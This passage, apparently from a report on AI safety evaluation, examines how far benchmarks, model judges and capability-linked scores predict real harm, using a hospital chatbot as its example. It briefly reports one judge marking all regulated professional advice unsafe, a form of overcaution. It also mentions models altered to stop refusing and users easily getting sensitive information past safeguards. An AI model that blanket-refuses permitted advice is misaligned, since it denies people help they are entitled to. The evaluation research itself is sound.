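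An incompetent model can also score as safe. AgentHarm gives AI agents harmful tasks and scores how much of each task they complete, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models, and the safest by this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose labels on R-Judge were barely better than chance. The headline score does not show whether it refused the harmful tasks or failed at them.

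The pass–fail rates that most safety benchmarks report can depend heavily on the answer format. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested five models on the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Removing the answer options raised measured safety by 4.8 percentage points on BBQ, a test of social bias, and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It lowered scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by 9.2 points. The two formats also used different scoring methods, so the gaps reflect scoring as well as wording. Because patients write in free text, a hospital has good reason to prefer open-ended items, but these are harder to score. Gringras reports that detecting refusals by keyword, instead of using a model as judge, would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

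### Checking the judge

Several teams have compared model judges with people, using agreement scores where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge decided whether a response broke a specific written rule. It agreed with people at 0.71, nearly as well as people agreed with each other (0.76). In *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages, GPT-4o reached 0.64, and many of the disagreements were over borderline cases. Three judges in *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which examines conversations with distressed or deluded users, agreed with human ratings of safety at 0.74 to 0.86 but with ratings of empathy at only 0.17 to 0.57.

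Judges seem to do well when the rule is explicit and a violation is visible in the text, but professional advice is harder to grade. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judges grade answers to two kinds of request. The first concerned violence, crime and similar dangers, and the second concerned advice in regulated fields such as finance, and automated decisions about people. They then translated the answers into five languages, and reworded those of the second kind, to see whether the verdicts changed. The judges were more consistent about violence than about advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all, while other judges passed nearly all of it.

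Percent agreement can hide this inconsistency. One judge, Command-A, gave the same safety verdict on advice across languages 98.7% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09. If a judge calls 98% of answers safe in each of two languages, the verdicts will match about 96% of the time even if they are unrelated (0.98² + 0.02²). Vishnubhotla and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can be too harsh when one label is very rare. Still, the uncorrected percentage doesn't help a hospital whose model gives harmful answers 3% of the time, because a judge that called every answer safe would be 97% accurate.

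Agreement with human raters is also only as good as the raters' judgments. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that human ratings often come from vague instructions, and that model judges tend to apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. They looked at three later papers that tested model judges on "fluency" in SummEval, a benchmark of text summaries. Only one used the original definition, and all three departed from the original rating procedure. Ratings of medical harm have the same weakness, since agreement among annotators was low in the clinical audit by Chen and colleagues.

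A judge's mistakes don't cancel out. Suppose it catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. A model that gives 3% harmful answers will appear to give 7.3% (0.80 × 3% + 0.05 × 97%), and one that gives 1% will appear to give 5.8%. The first model's rate is three times the second's but appears only about 1.3 times as high. Adding questions will make the estimates more precise without correcting this error.

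To measure these two error rates, a hospital can ask clinicians to grade a set of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. A random sample of 100 answers would include about three harmful ones, too few to estimate how often the judge misses them, so the set should also contain answers with planted errors. The hospital should repeat this check when it changes models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell warn that judges can become less reliable as models learn to hedge, explain their refusals and comply in part.

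### Comparing benchmarks for the same harm

If two benchmarks measure the same harm, they should rank models in a similar order. Psychologists call this convergent validity. They also look for discriminant validity, meaning that measures of different things should agree less closely. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske combined the two ideas in the multitrait-multimethod test, in which researchers measure several traits, each by several methods. Two scores may agree because they reflect the same trait or because they come from the same method. A trait therefore passes the test if its scores from different methods agree more closely than scores for different traits from the same method do.

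Khan and Hadfield-Menell treated harm categories as traits and benchmarks as methods. For fraud, they calculated how similarly the benchmarks ranked the 13 models on fraud prompts, and how similarly each benchmark ranked the models on fraud and on its other categories. In the table, 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Harm category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark | Passes? |
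|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | Yes |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | Yes |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | Yes |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | Yes |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | No |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | No |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | No |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | No |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | No |
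| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | No |

Four of the ten categories pass, but the pass mark divides them less sharply than that suggests. The top seven rows all lie within 0.03 of the line, and with 13 models such differences could easily be chance. The clear failures are the last three categories, where a model's rank depends mostly on which benchmark someone picked. The high figures in the third column deserve attention too. A model's rank on fraud predicts its rank on physical harm almost as well as another benchmark's fraud score does, so separate category scores may add little to the total. (Three of the 13 models had been altered to stop them refusing, which probably raises all the correlations, since every benchmark can spot a model that never refuses.)

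Overall rankings were stable only for the safest and least safe models. Gemma-2 stayed among the three safest under every combination of prompts and scorer, except those using the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which the researchers excluded. Two of the altered models stayed among the four least safe. In the middle, a finance model ranged over nine places and Meditron3, a medical model, over six. If a hospital is choosing between specialised models, their order is likely to depend on the benchmark.

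A larger comparison, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found similar problems using 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often produced rankings that agreed only weakly, and some correlations for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content were close to zero or negative. Gender bias and racial bias scores from one benchmark resembled each other more than gender bias scores from two different benchmarks did. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, having a model judge in common predicted similar rankings better than measuring the same concept did. A hospital that wants a second benchmark as a check should therefore choose one with a different scoring method, because two benchmarks that use the same kind of judge may agree for that reason alone.

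A hospital's own shortlist of six or seven models is too small for this comparison. In an early analysis of seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and one of R-Judge's measures, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

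Disagreement between benchmarks doesn't show that either is wrong. Benchmarks of refusal and over-refusal rank models in nearly opposite orders because they measure opposite faults. Two privacy benchmarks may be based on different definitions of privacy, and a hospital can only find out which one matches its own by reading their items. Some of the disputed privacy prompts in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's comparison are about using surveillance cameras or leaked data to find out about people. If the privacy harm on the hospital's list is a relative reading a patient's messages on a shared phone, those prompts don't test for it, even if the benchmarks agree.

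### Safety scores that track general capability

Benchmarks can also agree for a reason unrelated to safety, because stronger models do better on most tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how far this explains safety scores. They arranged the scores of a few dozen models on standard capability benchmarks in a matrix $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and put all the columns on a common scale. They then found the first principal component $v$, the set of weights for which the weighted total varies most from model to model. Each model's capability score is its weighted total,

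$$c_i = (Bv)_i$$

and this single number captured about 71% of the variation among chat models. The last step was to correlate $c$ with the models' ranking on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
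| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability, which allows developers to present a stronger model as a safer one. Whether a benchmark tracks capability can depend on the metric. On the same MMLU questions, two measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy correlated with accuracy at 0.96 and 0.20.

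Later tests support the general finding but complicate the details. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to others of their own kind, and that the relationship was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The accuracy score on BBQ, often the only bias result that developers publish, behaved more like a reasoning score than a bias score. One BBQ question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Ren and colleagues had found that the correlation with capability was −0.37 for BBQ's ambiguous questions and 0.77 for those whose text supplies the answer, so it matters which part a developer reports. The newer results held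 for models released before and after October 2024.

Wang and colleagues also found that the correlation depended on the metric. Models' balanced accuracy on R-Judge correlated with MMLU at 0.71, while the share of safe records they labelled correctly correlated at only 0.16.

A benchmark's strong correlation with capability is a more serious fault for a researcher than for a buyer. Researchers want to know whether a safety technique achieved something that a bigger model would not have achieved anyway. If a hospital's model gives wrong doses because it doesn't know the right ones, a dosing benchmark ought to favour more capable models, and the correlation is no reason to reject it. But a hospital that buys the model with the best medical knowledge could still get one that agrees with a patient who has already decided to double the dose. Stronger models were more sycophantic on the benchmark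 that Ren and colleagues used, and when Gringras tested six leading models from February 2026 on a sycophancy benchmark, only about a third of their answers were free of sycophancy.

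## Whether benchmark results predict what happens in use

A benchmark can pass every check on its items and scorer and still be a poor guide to what happens when patients use the model. Testing this requires comparing scores with a criterion, such as how often patients take the wrong dose. A hospital choosing between two models needs the benchmark to rank them in the order they would rank in use, while a hospital with a fixed limit on the failure rate also needs the score to predict the rate itself. Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that defenders of benchmarks usually have the ranking in mind, while critics object to treating the score itself as proof that a system is ready.

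### Rankings held on ImageNet, but levels fell

The best-known evidence on this comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), which rebuilt the test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10, but the models kept nearly the same order on both.

To explain the drop, they split the difference between a model's error on the old test set $S$ and on the new one $S'$ into three parts:

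$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

Here $D$ and $D'$ are the populations of images that the two test sets sample. The first part is the effect of tuning models to the old test, the second is the difference between the populations, and the third is sampling error. With 10,000 new images, sampling error accounts for about one percentage point. Newer models had a smaller drop, which is evidence against tuning and leaves the difference between the populations as the explanation. When the researchers kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the models' accuracies almost exactly matched the original ones. Small differences in how people selected photographs had lowered the best model's accuracy by about as much as the field had gained in five years.

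The relationship between old and new scores was close to a straight line. Rewritten in terms of error percentages, the ImageNet line is

$$e_{\text{new}} \approx 1.11\, e_{\text{old}} + 9.2$$

For a good model, most of the increase in error on the new test is therefore a fixed amount. A model that halves its error on the old test from 40% to 20% goes from about 54% to 31% on the new one, a reduction of about 43%. Anyone who knows the linear relationship between error rates on the two tests can correct for this, but a hospital doesn't know the relationship for its own patients until it collects some data.

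The ranking was also less stable among the top models. The leading ImageNet model fell to third place and the fourth-placed model rose to first, though only 0.4 points had separated them. Buyers mostly choose among leading models, which often differ only slightly. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation, meaning that they barely separated the best systems. Koyejo adds that rankings can fail when some developers train more heavily than others on material resembling the test. The replications also changed only the photographs, and nobody had to describe a problem to the models or act on their answers.

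### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford trial in which 1,298 UK adults read scenarios about ten medical conditions, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three models or to join a control group, whose members used whatever they would use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

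| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model names a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant conditions in a participant's answer, on average (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |

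On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but participants using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used the models, and the two groups chose the right level of care about as often. A health service that relied on the models' 94.9% score would have expected a large benefit that participants did not get.

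Two cheaper tests that used no human participants were poor predictors of how well people did with the models. The first used 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on a condition's questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded on the matching scenario. The scores were also largely uncorrelated with users' results, so they could not be used to identify the scenarios where users would do badly. The second test replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing the patient. For choosing care, a scenario score ten points higher among simulated patients corresponded to one only two or three points higher among people. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. The simulated patients were too uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten runs chose the right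 care or none did.

Three models are far too few to show whether the ranking of models carries over to patients, but the results in the table are not encouraging. Llama 3 was best at naming conditions on its own. Command R+ named them most often in conversation, though its lead was within the margin of error, and its users then named the fewest.

The trial has two obvious limits. Participants read about symptoms instead of having them, and the conversations took place between August and October 2024, so the models are now more than two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users will benefit.

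### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems. If such scores predicted performance in the laboratory, beginners with AI should have been able to do laboratory work that they could not do without it, which would matter for both medicine and biological weapons.

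Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. In a separate survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in prediction) had predicted the results.

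| Share completing the core sequence | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial is better evidence against a very large benefit from the models than against a modest one, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. A later analysis that pooled the tasks put the AI group's success rate at about 1.4 times the other group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of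 biological risk converged once respondents had seen the result and each other's estimates.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports that the mid-2025 models often gave the trial's participants wrong advice and that 2026 models give more accurate advice. The 5.2% is therefore not a reliable estimate for current systems. But better advice may not be enough by itself. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

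### Cases in which ability carried over

Models of the same generation helped novices greatly with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with up to 13 hours to work on them. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. The models' benchmark scores correctly suggested a large benefit but overstated it, because the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

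Trained users may benefit more from a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 medical students, in which 77.5% of those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first, compared with 32.4% of those without. Medical students know which findings matter and can recognise an implausible suggestion, which would explain why they benefited when the Oxford participants did not. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two trials used different cases.

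*ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents without an inexperienced user, on tasks that combine biology with software. Leading models match or exceed experts on these tasks. The researchers then tested one result in a physical laboratory, where OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which successfully assembled the DNA. One success does not establish a success rate, but most benchmarks lack this kind of check.

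Benchmark scores seem to predict results in use best when the real task resembles the test and the outcome doesn't depend on someone who is unsure what to ask or what to believe. A hospital whose model writes to patients meets neither condition. If the model drafts replies for pharmacists instead, an expert reads its output, but that output still depends on what patients write.

### Why the link breaks

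The Oxford transcripts show where accuracy fell from 94.9%. Models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, a drop of roughly 26 percentage points. The share of participants who gave one in their final answer was at least another 34 points lower.

The first loss comes mainly from what users tell the model. Of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, 16 began with a message that left out necessary information, and the user supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those. Test questions contain the relevant facts because an expert has put them there. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's own account and a ready-made case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by taking a history, and much of diagnosis depends on that. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, doctors' diagnoses from the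 referral letter and history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

Models can also take a medical history if instructed to. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomised 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to five versions of a system based on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user before settling on a diagnosis. The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average. A licensing examination could not have predicted this improvement, because it came from the questions the model asked. The system also outperformed clinicians who worked from the same transcripts, though the clinicians could not ask their own questions.

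That study measured whether the model's list of five possible diagnoses included the right one, but not what users believed or did afterwards, so it doesn't measure the second loss. In the Oxford trial, models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one trusted the model because it "seemed pretty confident".

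Most benchmarks use single questions, but long conversations create further opportunities for error. In two of the 30 transcripts, the model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the user gave more detail. The laboratory novices averaged 23 prompts a day for weeks, and their confidence that the models were helping fell between the second and eighth weeks. A model's answers can also depend on small differences in wording. Two Oxford participants described a brain bleed in very similar terms, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

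Other safeguards can make a model with a poor score do less damage than expected. For example, a pharmacist may catch a wrong dose, or a filter may block a dangerous request. But the existence of a safeguard doesn't show that it works. Hong and colleagues used models with their safety filters switched off, so their trial cannot show how much the filters would have prevented. In the on-screen study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards.

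### What a deployer can do

Before relying on a benchmark, a deployer can measure on a small scale how well the results predict what happens in its own application. Koyejo points out that product teams have this option but regulators mostly don't, because they often need evidence before anyone uses the system.

The hospital could start with a pilot in which the model drafts replies to 400 real messages while pharmacists answer the patients as usual. Clinicians would then grade the drafts. If 24 of the 400 are harmful, the rate is 6% (95% interval about 4% to 9%), twice the 3% that the benchmark suggested. To learn about the later steps, the hospital would let pharmacists use the drafts and would ask some patients what they now intend to do. It would record whether each message contained the necessary facts, whether the draft was right, whether the pharmacist corrected it and whether the patient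 understood the reply, to find out which step to fix. A comparison group that gets the existing service is essential. The Oxford researchers needed one to discover that participants named conditions better with a search engine than with a model.

A pilot of this size will probably miss rare harms. If a fatal error occurs once in 10,000 messages, there is a 96% chance that a sample of 400 will contain none. The hospital therefore also needs tests that deliberately pose dangerous questions, and it needs to keep counting incidents after deployment. It should record the model version, message, draft and sent reply for each incident, including errors that pharmacists caught in time. It should also count all messages to calculate incident rates. Complaints will not reveal missing warnings, so clinicians should regularly review a random sample of ordinary replies. Following up patients is worthwhile,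 but the data will be incomplete. Only 1,228 of the 13,917 people in Breda and colleagues' study reported a clinician's diagnosis.

The hospital has to re-estimate the relationship between the benchmark failure rate and the error rate in use whenever the model changes. Suppose an update halves the benchmark failure rate from 3% to 1.5%. If the error rate in use is always double the benchmark rate, it will fall from 6% to 3%. If it is always three points higher, which is closer to the ImageNet pattern, it will fall only to 4.5%. One pilot cannot distinguish between these possibilities because it provides only one pair of rates, which fits both. A new sample of 200 messages would at least reveal whether the predicted rate was badly wrong. At a true rate of 3%, the hospital should expect about six harmful drafts and would see 12 or more only about 2% of the time.

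Recent models still need such checks. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (November 2026) compared GPT-5.5 and two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems. All three sometimes underestimated how urgently a patient needed care. The paper limits its findings to the versions and settings it tested and calls for a separate evaluation of each version.

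Full trials can't keep up with that schedule; four new leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running. In METR's account of the trial's lessons, one of the trial's authors proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether benchmarks still predict outcomes, and using the benchmarks for each new model in between. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than one of the leading biology benchmarks ($2.9 million), but staff who could run it were harder to find than the money. The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result. The hospital would similarly need to be able to return to the previous model, or to having pharmacists write every reply, on the day it sees a bad result.

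## Choosing and weighting a set of benchmarks

No single benchmark will cover every harm on a hospital's list, so the hospital has to choose several and decide how much each result should count. The usual approach is to average the scores, which gives each harm the same weight whether it could occur every day or once a year, and whether it would be fatal or a nuisance.

### From harms to tests

The hospital can work through its list in this order:

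1. For each harm, find the benchmarks whose items could reveal it.
2. Reject those that fail inspection.
3. Mark every harm that is left without a usable test.
4. Write custom tests for the gravest of these gaps.
5. Fix the thresholds and weights, and only then look at any results.

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a version of the first step. A bank maps its use case to business domains and uses public scores in those domains to shortlist models. For contract review, the main domains are regulatory compliance and document management, so a model that leads on general reasoning may not make the list. The bank then chooses from the shortlist using an evaluation written for that use case. This approach is sensible because custom tests are too expensive to run on the dozens of models that public benchmarks can cover.

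For the second step, the hospital can add quick filters to the checks on items and scorers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses benchmark scores to estimate how much a model raises a given risk. It accepts a benchmark only if the best models still score well below the maximum, the tasks correspond directly to the behaviour in the risk scenario, and no AI system does the scoring. The last rule would exclude most tests of free-text medical advice, so a hospital would do better to measure an AI scorer's errors than to ban AI scoring. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) treats the benchmark itself as the source of risk. It lists ways a benchmark could mislead someone about a model, and credits the benchmark for each safeguard against them. The method assumes that the organisation behind the benchmark describes its practices accurately.

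The third step prevents an untested harm from being counted as a good result. A harm without a test adds nothing to a weighted total, just as if the model had never failed. Benchmark papers are little help in finding untested harms, since only 72 of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed document their blind spots.

A hospital with money for one more test may learn more from one chosen to settle its decision than from one that resembles the tests it already has. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* includes an experiment on this, using a database of materials instead of AI models. The benchmark recorded one property (formation energy), but the decision depended on another (whether the band gap exceeded a set value). One additional measurement, selected for its ability to settle the decision, resolved 72.0% of new cases, with wrong decisions in 0.54%. The measurement most like the benchmark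 resolved 15.1%, with wrong decisions in 3.69%. The comparison favored the first measurement, which was itself a calculation of the band gap. Still, a hospital that has run four tests of general medical knowledge should expect to learn little from a fifth.

In the same work, further measurement was worth paying for if it cost less than 20.7% of the cost of a wrong decision in the materials case, and less than 1.18% in a case about toxic chemicals. These thresholds are close to the error rates of decisions made from the benchmark alone (20.3% and 1.19%). So if existing tests would lead the hospital to the wrong choice one time in five, and the wrong choice would cost it $500,000, a custom test that reliably identifies the right choice is worth up to about $100,000.

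### Writing a custom test

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes NOHARM, a good model for a custom medical test. The researchers began with real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and rewrote 100 of them so that nobody could identify the patients. For each case, they used eight language models to generate actions a doctor might plausibly take, and physicians then condensed and checked the list. Three physicians rated every action. The list includes actions the doctor ought to take, so the scorer can detect omissions.

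Wu and colleagues also made ten variants of each case by changing details that should not affect the advice, such as an unrelated item in the patient's history. Every model did worse on the variants. This is a cheap way to test for fragility, but it adds less evidence than the number of items suggests, because a model that fails one version of a case tends to fail the others. They report a correlation within cases of between 0.5 and 0.85. For *n* items in groups of *m* with correlation $\rho$, the equivalent number of independent items is

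$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

A set of 1,100 items in groups of 11 provides about as much evidence as 116 to 183 independent items. So a hospital that writes 20 emergency scenarios and rewords each ten times has little more evidence about emergencies than the 20 original scenarios would provide.

The test should also stay private. Wu and colleagues published 30% of their cases and deliberately trained two models on those cases. Both models scored almost perfectly on the published cases and much lower on the unpublished ones.

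The hospital also has to set its thresholds before anyone sees the results, and its existing service is a good basis for them. If its telephone line misses 10% of emergencies, the hospital can rule out any model that misses more.

### Expected harm

With tests in place for the important harms, the hospital can combine the results into an estimate of expected harm:

$$H = N\sum_i e_i\, f_i\, s_i$$

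Here $N$ is the number of conversations in a month, $e_i$ is the exposure to harm *i* as a share of conversations, $f_i$ is the model's failure rate in those conversations, and $s_i$ is the severity of a failure. The failure rate should be the best estimate for real use, so if a pilot found twice the benchmark's error rate, $f_i$ should be the pilot's rate. Severity is the average harm per failure, including failures that somebody catches in time, so if pharmacists stop nine wrong doses in ten, it is a tenth of what it would be without them.

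*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses almost the same formula for deliberate misuse. It multiplies the number of attempts by the probability of success and the harm per success, measured in a unit fixed in advance, then subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI. A hospital should likewise subtract the harm that its existing service causes some patients.

The sum has one term for each harm, so if two benchmarks test for wrong doses, the hospital should combine their results into one failure rate before applying the formula. Otherwise it will count wrong doses twice. The hospital also needs a rule for failures that fit two harms. For instance, a refusal to discuss chest pain could count as a missed emergency or a needless refusal, but it should not count as both.

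### Adjusting for exposure

Yu and colleagues propose a simpler adjustment that leaves out severity. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how often such requests occur in real conversations:

$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1-\text{refusal rate})\times\text{prevalence}$$

They illustrate it with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalences from the WildChat collection. Two of their four reported results do not follow from the reported inputs.

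| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed result | Recomputed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.000011 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.000069 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The mistake changes which category the model appears to fail on most often. It is violence in the printed figures, by a factor of almost ten, but sexual content in the recomputed ones, by a factor of about six. The paper's appendix also puts sexual content well ahead of violence, so the mistake is probably confined to the table.

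The corrected figures support the adjustment equally well. The model's failure rates range from 2.2% to 19.4%, a ninefold difference, but the adjusted frequencies differ by a factor of about 800. Anyone who set priorities by refusal rate alone would badly misjudge how often users encounter each kind of failure.

The multiplication assumes that the requests counted in real conversations resemble the benchmark's items. A message that a filter flags as sexual may be a joke or a question about contraception, while the benchmark's items are requests that a model should refuse. The hospital can avoid this mismatch by using one written definition of, say, "dosing question" both to count messages in its logs and to select test items.

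Frequency alone would put self-harm at the bottom of the list. A self-harm failure would have to be about 800 times as bad as a sexual content failure for the two categories to matter equally. Many people would say that it is, so the hospital needs to rate severity to set priorities.

### Grading severity

The review includes 36 benchmarks that grade severity. Fourteen of them justify their grades with earlier research, industry standards or AI usage policies. The other 22 rely on their designers' own judgment or labels from a language model, or have no stated reason for their grades.

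Recent benchmarks continue the practice. In *MME-Safety* (2026), which tests models on combinations of images and text, GPT-4o rates the harm behind each request from 0 to 10. Minor, reversible harms get 1 to 3, and lethal or catastrophic ones get 7 to 10. These ratings rank harms by severity, but the benchmark also averages them. Three minor harms rated 3 each then total 9, which outweighs a death rated 7. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific requests, multiplies a severity level from 1 to 5 by ratings of the model's answer. Level 4 therefore counts as exactly twice as bad as level 2, although the definitions of the levels don't guarantee that.

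A hospital that multiplies by severity needs severity scores whose ratios are meaningful. In a demonstration benchmark on teenagers' conversations about mental health, Yu and colleagues took four levels of need from a clinical assessment tool and had experts convert them from 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The top level then counts ten times as much as the lowest non-zero level, rather than three times as much under the original numbers. Other experts might choose different values, but they can see which ones they disagree with.

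NOHARM's grades for errors are better founded than its weights. Its physicians rated each action on a nine-point scale that combines an established method for judging whether treatment is appropriate with the World Health Organization's definitions of harm. The overall score weights mild, moderate and severe errors 1:8:24. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians call it severe. Otherwise it drops to moderate, so a single dissenting physician cuts its weight from 24 to 8. Wu and colleagues chose the weights by searching for values at which small changes would barely alter the ranking of models. That is reasonable for a leaderboard, but a stable ranking is not evidence that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

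A more direct way to get ratios is to ask people which trades they would accept, for example how many needless refusals they would tolerate to prevent one missed emergency. Clinicians and patients will give different answers, so the hospital should record the spread as well as the average.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer questions about medicines and expects 100,000 conversations a month. The numbers here are invented. The hospital sets the severity of an abusive reply at 1 and rates the other failures against it.

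| Harm | Exposure | Severity | Model A fails | Model B fails | Harm from A | Harm from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 2% | 50 | 4% | 6% | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Missed emergency | 0.2% | 500 | 20% | 8% | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| Needless refusal | 60% | 0.5 | 2% | 6% | 600 | 1,800 |
| Abusive reply | 0.1% | 1 | 1% | 10% | 1 | 10 |
| **Plain average or total** | | | **6.75%** | **7.5%** | **24,601** | **15,810** |

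Model A has the better average and fails less often on three of the four harms. But it would miss 40 emergencies a month, compared with 16 for model B, and its expected harm is over 50% higher.

The plain average wrongly favors model A, mostly because it gives abusive replies the same weight as the other three failures. One percentage point of failure adds 1,000 units of harm for wrong doses or missed emergencies, 300 for needless refusals and 1 for abusive replies. Model A's nine-point lead on abuse prevents only nine units of harm, but without the abuse scores model A would have the worse average (8.7% against 6.7%).

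The result depends on the severities. If $s_E$ is the severity of a missed emergency and the other figures stay as they are, model B has less expected harm when

$$7{,}810 + 16\,s_E < 4{,}601 + 40\,s_E, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad s_E > 134$$

So the staff only have to agree that a missed emergency is worse than about 134 abusive replies, or a little under three wrong doses. They don't have to agree that it is 500 times as bad as an abusive reply.

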